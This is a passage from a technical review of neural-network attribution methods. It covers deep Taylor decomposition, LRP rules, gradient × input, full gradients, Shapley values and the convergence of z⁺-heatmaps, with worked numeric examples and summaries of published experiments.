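The output neuron has only positive weights and no bias, so each hidden neuron's factor is 0.5 for every input. At (2, 1), the hidden neurons have activations 1, 0 and 3 and relevances 0.5, 0 and 1.5. The z⁺-rule gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of 0.5, and every expansion is exact. Montavon and colleagues use the example to show that these scores change continuously where x₁ = x₂, while the scores from a single expansion of the whole network jump there.

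### Why the hidden layers do not use the w²-rule

The w²-rule avoids the curvature because its shares depend only on the weights. Each lower neuron receives a fixed fraction of each upper neuron's relevance, so if the upper relevances are piecewise affine in the activations, the lower relevances are too. In the example with weights 1, 1 and −1, every lower neuron receives (a₁ + a₂ − a₃)/3, which is affine wherever the upper neuron is active.

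The w²-rule's roots may lie outside the permitted range. At (0, 2, 1), the upper neuron's output is 1 and the nearest root is (−1/3, 5/3, 4/3), but ReLU activations cannot be negative. In the 2015 preprint, Montavon and colleagues therefore mark the rule as unsuitable for nonnegative inputs, which include the activations of every hidden ReLU layer.

The next step down is also a problem because the first neuron in this example has an activation of zero but receives a relevance of 1/3, so its relevance cannot have the form a₁c₁. The training-free model then has no relevance neuron for it, and the rule has to pass relevance down through a neuron that contributed nothing to the output. The training-free derivation assumes the z⁺-rule in the layer above because this rule supplies the factor aⱼ, so all layers except the first must use it. The first layer can use the w²- or z^B-rule because no further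 expansion follows.

### Conservation without an exact expansion

The deep z⁺-rule conserves relevance even when cⱼ is far from constant. It multiplies Rⱼ by fractions that add up to 1, so the lower layer receives the same total whatever function Rⱼ is. As with one layer, the scores are never negative, and biases at or below zero ensure the rule is defined for every neuron with relevance.

In the one-layer network, the scores add up to the neuron's relevance because the zero-order term and the remainder of its expansion are both zero. In a deep network, the rule is in general an exact expansion only of a surrogate, which is aⱼ times the value of cⱼ at the data point. The surrogate equals the true relevance at that point because cⱼ was computed there, so its scores have the correct sum even if its slope and its values elsewhere are wrong. In the worked example, the surrogate 0.5a₁ distributes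 the correct total of 0.5, although the true relevance has a slope of zero at the root.

The sum of the scores thus reveals errors in the min–max model but not in the training-free model. Montavon and colleagues list the training-free method as conservative and the min–max method as conservative up to a fitting error, but the training-free model does not necessarily approximate the true relevance more closely.

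### The experiment with two layers

Montavon and colleagues tested both models on the task from their one-layer experiment, detecting a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor. The new network had 400 ReLU neurons in its first layer, summed in groups of four to give 100 units. These fed another 400 ReLU neurons, whose sum was the output. As before, the biases could not be positive.

They used the z⁺-rule in the top layer and the z^B-rule for the pixels. They trained the min–max model for the first layer in parallel with the network to predict the relevance that the z⁺-rule assigned to the 100 units. For comparison, they again included sensitivity analysis and the plain Taylor method.

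| Method | Sum of the pixel scores | Appearance of the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | not comparable with the output | unbalanced and incomplete, with some relevance on the border and the distractor |
| Plain Taylor, nearest root | loses relevance | little relevance in the background, but some on the distractor |
| Deep Taylor, min–max | close to the output | more balanced and less affected by the distractor |
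| Deep Taylor, training-free | equal to the output | similar in quality to min–max |

All four methods placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues take the similar quality of the two deep Taylor variants as a sign that the training-free model's approximations are also valid in practice.

This is some evidence for the approximations, because the min–max model learns the relevance from many examples and does not assume a constant cⱼ. But the two methods share the top-layer scores and the rule for the pixels, which makes similar heatmaps more likely. The paper shows heatmaps for 12 positive examples, and their quality was compared by eye. The network used sum-pooling, so the pooling ratio was always 1 and the experiment could not test whether treating it as constant is justified.

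The training-free method's exact sums again follow from the algebra alone. The min–max method's small deviations are more informative because they measure how well the model fits the relevance it was trained to predict.

### CaffeNet and GoogleNet

For large image classifiers, Montavon and colleagues used only the training-free model. They applied it to unmodified copies of CaffeNet and GoogleNet, which other groups had trained on ImageNet, and took the test images from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. They used the z^B-rule for the first layer and the z⁺-rule for all higher convolutional and fully connected layers. To get one score per pixel, they added up the relevances of the three color channels.

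The comparison included only one other method, sensitivity analysis, because the root search of the plain Taylor method required too much computation for networks of this size. The deep Taylor heatmaps highlighted the dorsal fin of a shark and the head of a cat, and they covered both frogs in an image with two, whereas sensitivity analysis gave one frog more importance than the other. The 2015 preprint shows eight images. In two difficult ones, which show overlapping sheep on a background of the same color and a scooter in a busy street, Montavon and colleagues report that a significant amount of relevance went to the background.

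The heatmaps for the two networks were similar, but GoogleNet's had better spatial resolution, which Montavon and colleagues connect with that network's higher accuracy. They do not measure the quality of these heatmaps and refer to a separate study for a quantitative comparison of similar methods.

The two networks also violate several assumptions of the derivation. Both have positive biases, which received part of the relevance. Both contain normalization layers, which divide each activation by a function of neighbouring activations. The backward pass skipped these layers and assigned the relevance of each normalized activation to the original activation. This is an exact expansion only if the divisor is constant, another assumption like that of a constant cⱼ. The tutorial mentions an alternative rule by Binder and others, based on a local Taylor expansion of the normalization function.

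Max-pooling, which both networks use, requires a choice between exactness and continuity. A max-pool is piecewise linear, so an expansion at the origin is exact and gives all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation. Bach and colleagues had used this winner-take-all rule. Montavon and colleagues instead recommend sharing the relevance in proportion to the activations, so that the explanation does not jump when a different neuron's activation becomes the largest. For new networks, they advise sum- or average-pooling, which fits the deep Taylor derivation better.

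## The affine map of a whole ReLU network and gradient × input (2016–2019)

The output of a ReLU network is piecewise affine, although the relevance of a hidden neuron is generally curved. For almost any input, one can calculate the weights and constant of the local affine function exactly, without a relevance model. In 2016 and 2017, three groups showed that the basic LRP rule computes the input terms of this function.

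### The weights and the constant

For a given input, one can replace the ReLUs of layer l with a diagonal matrix Dₗ that has a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. If Wₗ contains the layer's weights and bₗ its biases, its activations are

aₗ = Dₗ(Wₗaₗ₋₁ + bₗ).

Suppose that the last layer, L, has no ReLU. Inserting each layer into the next gives f(x) = Ax + b, with

A = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁

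b = b_L + Σₗ W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ W_{l+1} Dₗ bₗ,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. Each entry of A adds up the products of the weights along all paths from one pixel to the output, counting only paths on which every neuron is active. The constant b does the same for paths that start at a bias.

The matrices Dₗ depend on x, but A and b stay the same until a neuron switches on or off. In *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026) prove that the network is affine in a small ball around any input where no neuron's sum is exactly zero, and A is the network's gradient inside that ball. They use the coefficients of this affine map to explain networks whose weights are probability distributions. Sampling the weights repeatedly gives an uncertainty range for each coefficient.

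For example, take a network with two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5.

At (2, 1), the hidden activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 3.5. Both neurons are active, so the ReLUs can be left out:

f = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5.

The input terms are 2 and 3. The constant consists of −2 from the bias of h₁ and 0.5 from the output bias.

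This formula holds only where both neurons are active. At the origin it gives −1.5, but the network outputs 0.5 because h₁ is inactive there. The constant b is therefore the local affine function's value at the origin, which can differ from the network's output there.

### LRP-0 and gradient × input

If the denominators include the biases, the basic rule of Bach and colleagues, known as LRP-0, is

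Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ.

For a ReLU network, every neuron then receives its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to it, Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ. The proof works downwards from the output. The output neuron's relevance and its sum are both f(x), so they cancel and leave aᵢwᵢ, which has the required form. Now suppose that the claim holds for the neurons j of some layer. Inserting Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ into the rule gives

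Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂aⱼ.

By the chain rule, ∂f/∂aᵢ is the same sum with the activation function's derivative, φ′(zⱼ), in place of aⱼ/zⱼ. For a ReLU, φ′(zⱼ) and aⱼ/zⱼ are both 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, so the two sums are equal and the scores at the input layer are gradient × input. The only exception is when zⱼ is exactly zero, where the rule gives 0/0.

In the example, the output neuron passes 4 to h₁ and −1 to h₂. Neuron h₁ has the sum 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so it passes 4 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. Neuron h₂ passes −2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The totals for x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 3, as in the affine function.

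In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) followed the relevance through two successive layers and found that the activation between them cancels. One variant of LRP-0 adds a small number ε to the denominators for numerical stability. They pointed out that gradient × input gives the exact limit of this variant as ε goes to 0, without dividing by small numbers. They stated the result for all piecewise linear activation functions, but their argument covers only ReLU and pooling, and it requires every linear piece to pass through the origin.

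Kindermans, Müller and colleagues gave a proof by induction in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016), treating each bias as the weight of an additional neuron with a constant activation of 1. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues proved more generally that, for any activation function, LRP-0 multiplies the input by a modified gradient in which the gate ratio φ(z)/z replaces the derivative. This makes the rule easy to implement, because standard software lets users override the derivative of an activation function. Two later attempts to unify attribution methods, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), include the equivalence for ReLU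 networks among their theorems.

Gradient × input can give negative scores, because A can have negative entries. Ancona and colleagues consider this an advantage over deep Taylor decomposition, which assumes that no input counts against the output. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, the output rose when they removed the pixels that a method had marked as negative evidence, so the assumption did not hold there.

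### Networks without biases

If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every neuron's sum by t. No neuron switches on or off, and the output is multiplied by t as well. The network is therefore positively homogeneous, f(tx) = t·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions:

∇f(x)·x = f(x).

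Gradient × input is then conservative. The theorem agrees with the formula for b, in which every term contains a bias. It also confirms the result that Montavon and colleagues derived from a root just off the origin.

Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along the straight line from a chosen baseline to x and multiplies the average by x minus the baseline. Its scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline. If the baseline is the origin and the network has no biases, the gradient is constant along the line, so the average is the gradient at x and the scores equal gradient × input.

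*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to design networks. Removing the bias from every layer makes a single gradient calculation equivalent to Integrated Gradients, which otherwise needs many. Removing the biases reduced accuracy only marginally in the experiments, although earlier work had argued that they are important for performance. The saving matters most when the attributions are part of the training objective, because training then computes them repeatedly.

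Removing the biases also means that a change in contrast that multiplies all pixels by the same factor cannot affect which class gets the highest score. But an input of all zeros then produces an output of zero for every class, which may be a problem if such inputs are meaningful.

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, explains the difference between a neuron's activation and its activation on a reference input. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference equals LRP-0 if the network has no biases and its activation function is zero at zero. LRP-0, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients therefore all give the same scores in a ReLU network without biases when the reference is zero.

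### A separate term for each bias

With biases, the input terms add up to f(x) − b. In the example they add up to 5, although the output is 3.5. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for the difference by treating the biases as additional inputs. Multiplying x and all the biases by t multiplies the output by t, so Euler's theorem gives

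f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ.

They call the two sets of terms together the full gradients. The second sum equals the constant b, split among the neurons. In the example, the bias term is −2 for h₁, 0 for h₂, which has no bias, and 0.5 for the output. LRP-0 implies the same split, because the part of Rⱼ that it doesn't pass to the inputs, Rⱼ · bⱼ/zⱼ, equals bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ.

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that no map with one score per input can have two properties at once. One of them, completeness, requires that the scores and the input together determine the output. The other, weak dependence, requires the scores to stay the same within each affine region. The reason is that an affine function of d inputs has d + 1 parameters, and d scores are generally too few to encode them. Full gradients have both properties because they also include scores for the biases. (For weak dependence,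 the input part is the gradient itself, without the multiplication by x.)

Integrated Gradients is complete, so its scores cannot be constant within a region. In the example, with the origin as the baseline, x₁ gets 0.67 at (2, 1) but −0.33 at (1, 0.5), although its coefficient is 1 at both points. Srinivas and Fleuret give a similar example and call such results counterintuitive, but the path from the origin explains the negative score. Along it, increasing x₁ lowers the output until h₁ becomes active, and at (1, 0.5) this part of the path still outweighs the rest in the average.

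Scores for biases can also be counterintuitive. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so full gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first constant and nothing to x. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns it all to x. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer the full-gradient attribution because it does not depend on a baseline, but that attribution leaves out that x had to increase for the output to reach 1.

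The drawback of ignoring the biases is that gradient × input does not reflect some changes to the network. If the output bias in the example changed from 0.5 to −3.5, the output would fall from 3.5 to −0.5, but the input terms would still be 2 and 3.

For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a heatmap called FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each map to the range from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add the maps together. The heatmap's values therefore no longer sum to the network's output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the implementation also omits the bias terms of the fully connected layers. FullGrad did better than competing methods in two tests that remove pixels according to their scores, one of which also retrains the network. Both tests used the processed heatmap, so they provide little evidence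 about the exact decomposition behind it.

### Leaving biases out of the denominators

Leaving the biases out of the denominators, as in the signed rule from the 2015 derivation, also makes the input scores add up to the output. In the example, this rule splits the output of 3.5 in the proportions 4 to −1, giving 4.67 to h₁ and −1.17 to h₂. After the next step, x₁ has a score of about 0.78 and x₂ about 2.72.

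| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, or LRP-0 with biases in the denominators | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP-0 without biases in the denominators | 0.78 | 2.72 | 3.5 |
| Taylor expansion at the root (1.5, 0) | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from the origin | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |

Only the first row contains the terms of the affine function. The second row has the correct sum, but leaving out the biases rescales the relevance by a different amount at each neuron. Relevance that passes through h₁ is reduced by a third relative to relevance that passes through h₂, so x₁ loses more than half its score and x₂ loses less than a tenth.

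The second and third rows are both exact decompositions, with roots in the same affine region as (2, 1). The root for the second row is (1.22, 0.09).

Leaving out the biases can also produce very large scores. If a neuron has input terms of 2 and −1.99 and a bias of 1, its output is 1.01. Without the bias, the denominator is 0.01, and the inputs get scores of 202 and −200.99.

### Max-pooling and batch normalization

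Max-pooling fits into the affine function without approximation. As long as the same neuron has the largest activation in its pool, the pooling layer copies that activation, so it acts as a matrix with a single 1 in each row. It is also positively homogeneous and adds no constant. The points where another neuron's activation becomes the largest form additional boundaries between affine regions. Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues both include max-pooling in their proofs, using the winner-take-all rule. If a rule instead divides relevance among the pool's neurons in proportion to their activations, the result no longer equals gradient × input.

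Batch normalization rescales activations using their mean μ and standard deviation σ. During training, it calculates both from the current batch of examples, so the output for one image depends on the others. At inference it uses stored averages, and the layer becomes an affine function of each activation:

γ(a − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)a + (β − γμ/σ),

where γ and β are learned constants. The last term acts as a bias. A network can therefore have no explicit biases and still not be homogeneous. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that in practical networks these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones, so a method that counts only the explicit biases may miss most of b.

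### Shapley values and local coefficients (2025–2026)

Høyheim and colleagues recently compared the affine function with other attribution methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs at random points near x. If all the points lie in the ball where the network is affine, LIME recovers A and b as the number of points grows. Integrated Gradients gives the local coefficients multiplied by x minus the baseline if the whole path from the baseline to x lies in the ball. Høyheim and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, since the baseline is normally far from x. The result also holds if the path leaves the ball but stays in one affine region, as the path from the origin does in a network without biases.

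Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, start from three common requirements. The scores must add up to the change in the function's output from a baseline, an input that never affects the function must score zero, and the scores for a sum of functions must be the sums of their scores. For a twice differentiable function, any method that meets these requirements gives the scores of gradient × (input − baseline) plus its scores for the Taylor remainder. If small changes to the function cause only small changes in the scores, the function's largest second derivative limits the size of the remainder's scores. An affine function has zero second derivatives, so all such methods give it the same scores.

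They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks and then reducing the smoothing to zero. But the second derivative at each smoothed kink then grows without limit, so the bound becomes useless for a network with kinks. The example shows why there can be no general agreement. Integrated Gradients satisfies all three requirements, but its scores of 0.67 and 2.33 are far from 2 and 3 because h₁ switches on between the origin and the data.

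Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the requirements are too restrictive and keep only the one about sums of functions. In one version of their alternative for two inputs between 0 and 1, the score of an input is the function's average over all values of the other input. For x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), the scores are 2.5 and 3.5, which add up to 6 instead of 4, so conservation fails even for a linear function.

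Shapley values, which come from game theory, differ from the local coefficients in another way. One starts with the average output over the data and fixes the inputs to their actual values one at a time. The score of an input is the average change in the expected output when it is fixed, taken over all possible orders. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study a function that equals a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ if x₆ is zero or negative and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ if x₆ is positive. For an input with a negative x₆, the values of x₃ and x₄ have no effect on the output as long as x₆ stays negative. Yet if the inputs are independent, the Shapley value of x₃ is

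K · a₃(x₃ − E[x₃]),

where E[x₃] is the average of x₃ and K is proportional to the probability that x₆ is positive. The score arises from the orders in which x₃ is fixed before x₆, when the second formula is still possible.

Amoukou and Brunel's general theorem assumes independent inputs and box-shaped regions. They claim that ReLU networks have the same problem, although the regions of these networks usually have slanted boundaries. A single neuron is enough to confirm this. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independently 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the neuron is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3). At (0, 2) the neuron is inactive, so its output and both coefficients are zero, but the Shapley values are −0.375 for x₁ and 0.125 for x₂.

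Amoukou and Brunel regard such scores as errors because they think a local explanation should not credit inputs that have no local influence. But the two methods measure different things. The Shapley values add up to −0.25, which is the actual output minus the neuron's average output of 0.25. They attribute the lower output mainly to x₁, whose value of 0 keeps the neuron inactive. The local coefficients describe only the effect of small input changes, which would not change the output here.

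### Small regions, noisy gradients and distractors

An exact local function may still explain little if it holds only in a tiny region. Suppose that a network with one input equals 10x − 9 just below x = 1.002 and −10x + 11.04 just above it. The two pieces meet at 1.02, so the function has a small peak there:

| Input | Output | Gradient × input | Constant b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.01 | 10.01 | −9 |
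| 1.003 | 1.01 | −10.03 | 11.04 |

The inputs are nearly identical and the outputs are the same, but the score changes from about 10 to about −10. Each row correctly describes the function near its input.

Removing the biases would restore conservation without removing this instability. If a second input c replaces the constant 1, the two pieces become 10x − 9c and −10x + 11.04c, with no bias. At c = 1, the scores of x are the same as before, and c gets the −9 or 11.04 that was the bias. The two scores now add up to the output in both cases, but they still change sign from one case to the other.

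Ancona and colleagues found signs of this problem in large networks. They set random groups of n inputs to zero and measured the correlation between the sum of those inputs' scores and the change in the output. On the image classifier Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of an input's effect, and their heatmaps contained high-frequency noise. These methods included Integrated Gradients, so averaging gradients along a path did not solve the problem.

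They also prove that none of the methods they compared can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. For example, the neuron max(0, x₁ − x₂), which has no bias, outputs 1 at (2, 1), where its inputs have scores of 2 and −1. Setting x₁ to zero makes the neuron inactive, so the output falls by only 1 rather than 2. The conserved sum of the scores correctly predicts the effect of removing both inputs, but an individual score need not predict the effect of removing one.

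*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes activation × gradient as prone to noisy fluctuations. For most of their analysis of how hidden neurons contribute to the output, they use Integrated Gradients with ten steps instead. In the image classifier ResNet-50, however, contributions were concentrated in fewer places than activations whichever method they used.

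Kindermans and colleagues raise an objection that applies even to a linear model, which has a single region. They accept that gradient × input is a valid decomposition of the function the network computes for a given input, but argue that it assumes data without noise or distracting patterns. In a simple example from *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), x₁ is a signal y plus a distractor ε, x₂ is the distractor alone, and a model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. If y = 1 and ε = 5, the input is (6, 5), and gradient × input gives scores of 6 and −5. The scores describe the calculation correctly, but most of their size comes from the distractor, which cancels out in the output.

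Kindermans and colleagues propose choosing the root according to how the data arise, so that the scores reflect the signal instead. In this example, changing only the signal means moving in the direction (1, 0) to the root (5, 5), which gives scores of 1 and 0. This decomposition is as exact as the first, but the direction can't be found from the network's weights alone. It requires knowledge of the data, and they estimate it by regression.

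They compared several rules on a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, adding increasing random noise to the images. Without noise, the LRP-0 heatmaps were very crisp, partly because black pixels have the value zero and so get no relevance. As the noise increased, the LRP-0 heatmaps deteriorated, while heatmaps from the gradient alone remained fairly stable. The comparison was preliminary and relied on judging a few heatmaps by eye.

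## Root points outside the affine region and freely chosen explanations (2020–2022)

The z⁺-rule avoids the large positive and negative scores that cancel in gradient × input. However, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that in deep networks, z⁺-heatmaps hardly depend on the later layers, including the last one, which determines the predicted class. Sixt and Landgraf then looked for the cause in the theory of deep Taylor decomposition.

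### Why z⁺-heatmaps become alike

One can write a propagation rule as a matrix Z for each layer. Column j contains the fractions of Rⱼ that neuron j passes to each neuron below. The relevance of the lower layer is then Z times the relevance of the upper layer, and the heatmap is

R = Z₁Z₂ ⋯ Z_L · r,

where r contains the explained output in one position and zeros elsewhere. Explaining a different class changes r but not the matrices below it.

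Suppose every layer has two neurons. Under the z⁺-rule, each neuron passes 3/4 of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 1/4 to the other. Under a signed rule, the fractions might be 1.5 and −0.5. The table below shows how a relevance of 1 spreads from output A, above the first neuron, and from output B, above the second.

| Layers | z⁺-rule, output A | z⁺-rule, output B | Signed rule, output A | Signed rule, output B |
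|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) | (2.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, 2.5) |
| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) | (16.5, −15.5) | (−15.5, 16.5) |

Both rules conserve relevance. Under the z⁺-rule, the difference between the two heatmaps halves with each layer, and after ten layers no score differs by more than 0.001. Under the signed rule, the difference doubles with each layer, so the heatmaps stay distinct, but their scores become much larger than the output.

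The z⁺-heatmaps become alike because different neurons pass relevance to the same neurons below. The overlap between two neurons is the smaller of their two shares for each lower neuron, summed over all lower neurons. In the example, the overlap is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If every pair of neurons in a layer overlaps by at least ω, the total absolute difference between two heatmaps with the same sum shrinks to at most 1 − ω times its previous size. This argument requires each neuron's shares to be nonnegative and add up to 1.

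Sixt and colleagues prove a more general theorem. If a sequence of nonnegative matrices approaches a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns, their product converges to a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of the same vector. Nonnegative columns are perpendicular when they have no positive entries in the same position. Multiplying a rank-one matrix by any vector gives a multiple of one fixed vector, so the last layer can only rescale the heatmap or flip its sign. Normalizing the heatmap for display removes the scale.

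The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also simulated products of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. When the matrices were nonnegative, the columns of their product converged exponentially fast to a single direction. After seven multiplications, the columns had the same direction to within the computer's numerical precision.

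Relevance converges more slowly in convolutional layers because neurons at distant image positions share no inputs. At first it converges only within each position, then across the image once enough overlapping filters have connected the positions.

The theorem does not involve root points or remainders, and the convergence can occur even when every Taylor expansion is exact. One example is a linear network with two neurons in each layer, one with weights 3 and 1 and the other with weights 1 and 3. At the input (1, 1), its z⁺-shares are the 3/4 and 1/4 from the table. The heatmaps are correct here because the network's own outputs come to depend on the two inputs in nearly equal proportions. In trained networks, negative weights can keep these proportions different across outputs, but the z⁺-rule loses this class information because it leaves out negative contributions.

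### Changing the class, the weights and the relevance

Sixt and colleagues tested for convergence in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images. They compared the heatmap for the correct class with that for a random class, using a structural similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The z⁺-rule and the other converging methods scored very close to 1, while the remaining methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For an image of a cat and a dog, VGG-16's z⁺-heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

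They also replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last layer down. This changes the network's decisions, but the heatmaps of the converging methods stayed nearly the same even after some convolutional layers had random weights.

A third test changed only the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues inserted two random relevance vectors at an upper layer, propagated both downwards, and measured the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for all methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. With the z⁺-rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the small six-layer network. In convolutional layers they calculated the cosine separately at each position, so the upper layers could still change how strongly each position counts even when the cosine is high.

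The best evidence about the cause comes from DeepLIFT, which propagates positive and negative relevance separately but switches one to the other at negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this switching, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted. But negative scores do not always prevent convergence. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 subtracts negative contributions and still converged. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less in VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisier.

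Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the usual image collections contain one class of object per image. A heatmap that highlights the only object looks right whether or not it depends on the class.

### Proposition 1: the region of valid roots

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) analyze the general layer-by-layer expansion without assuming a particular rule or the training-free model. In their first proposition, they state that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region where one may choose the roots. Wherever a layer's relevance function has a fixed gradient, so does the part of the network above that layer.

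They prove this by induction from the output. If the decomposition is conservative, it also follows more directly, because the relevances of a layer add up to the output. If they all have constant gradients on some set, the output does too. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that deep Taylor decomposition cannot avoid the tiny affine regions of deep networks, although avoiding them was one reason for not expanding the whole network at once.

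This conclusion holds for a root that has to be valid for every neuron of the layer. But deep Taylor decomposition uses a separate root for each neuron, and the region for a single neuron can be larger. Take the one-layer network

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − 0.5)

at (1, 1), where its neurons output 2 and 0.5. For the first neuron, both the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule use the root (0, 0), and each input gets a score of 1. The expansion is exact, because the first neuron is affine between the root and the data. The second neuron is inactive near (0, 0), though, so the gradient of f is (1, 1) on the active side of this root and (2, 1) at the data.

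The root thus lies outside the affine region of f without causing any error. Montavon and colleagues (2016) expand a neuron on its "active set", the set of all inputs for which its output is positive. The active set is the relevant region in a one-layer network, but in deeper networks a hidden neuron's true relevance also depends on the layers above, so the gradient of that relevance can change within the active set.

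### Propositions 2 and 3: fixed and moving roots

The next two propositions depend on how the root changes when the data change. In the simplest case, a neuron's relevance is a slope s times the difference between its activation a and its root ã. If the slope is constant, the product rule gives

dR/da = s · (1 − dã/da).

The expansion one layer further down uses this derivative, so the root's movement affects the final scores.

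If the root is locally constant, dã/da is zero and the derivative is s. Repeating the step down to the inputs multiplies the slopes according to the chain rule. Proposition 2 states that, apart from any relevance remaining at the root, the result is

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

This is gradient × input when the root is at the origin. If each neuron has its own root, its part of the gradient multiplies the difference between the input and that root.

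Sixt and Landgraf point out that a fixed root for each affine region would be a natural choice, because one would have to search only once per region. But deep Taylor decomposition would then depend on the gradient it was meant to improve on. The w²- and z⁺-rules differ from gradient × input because their roots move with the input. For example, the w²-rule uses the nearest point on a neuron's hyperplane, which moves when the input moves parallel to the hyperplane.

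Proposition 3 covers such moving roots. Its formula contains the derivatives of the roots. Because the theory does not restrict these derivatives, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that deep Taylor decomposition can justify any explanation.

A small network illustrates this. Let its output be max(0, a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are copies of two nonnegative inputs, and let the data point be (2, 1). The output is 1, and every point (t, t) with t ≥ 0 is a permitted root. The relevances of the two neurons are

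R₁ = a₁ − t and R₂ = t − a₂.

If t is always 1.5, both relevances are 0.5. Each depends on only one input, so the inputs must also get 0.5 each. Now let the root move according to

t = 1.5 + 10(a₁ − 2) + 11(a₂ − 1).

At the data point, t is still 1.5 and both relevances are still 0.5. But each relevance now depends on both inputs:

R₁ = −9x₁ − 11x₂ + 29.5 and R₂ = 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 29.5.

Expanding these functions at suitable roots gives the following scores:

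| Function | Root | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | (2.3, 0.8) | 2.7 | −2.2 |
| R₂ | (1.7, 1.25) | 3 | −2.5 |
| Total | | 5.7 | −4.7 |

The scores add up to the output, and every expansion is exact. All the roots are nonnegative, and those in the table lie in the same affine region as the data. Other choices of t and the roots can produce any pair of scores that adds up to 1. Extreme scores required a root far from the data for the single neuron in the 2015 derivation, but a nearby root can produce them when the layer above has a moving root. Even if the scores had to be nonnegative, the output could still be split between the two inputs in any proportion.

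Nobody uses roots like these in practice, and each established rule specifies its own root. The objection is that exactness does not favour the established rules over the alternatives. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues described the root point as the one free variable of the Taylor decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf show that in deep networks the root's movement is also a free choice, even if its location at the data point is fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) generalises this argument, tracing many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices.

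### When the second derivatives vanish

In the proof of Proposition 3, the root moves with the data, so the slope at the root could change too, which would add a second derivative to the product rule. Sixt and Landgraf set this derivative to zero because ReLU networks are piecewise affine.

But the term contains the upper layer's relevance, which may not be piecewise affine even though the network is. The relevance is affine within a region if the roots in the layers above are constant or affine functions of the activations, as in the example with t, but it can be curved after a z⁺-step. In the earlier example with R₁ = a₁²/(a₁ + 1), the second derivative is 2/(a₁ + 1)³, which is 0.25 at a₁ = 1.

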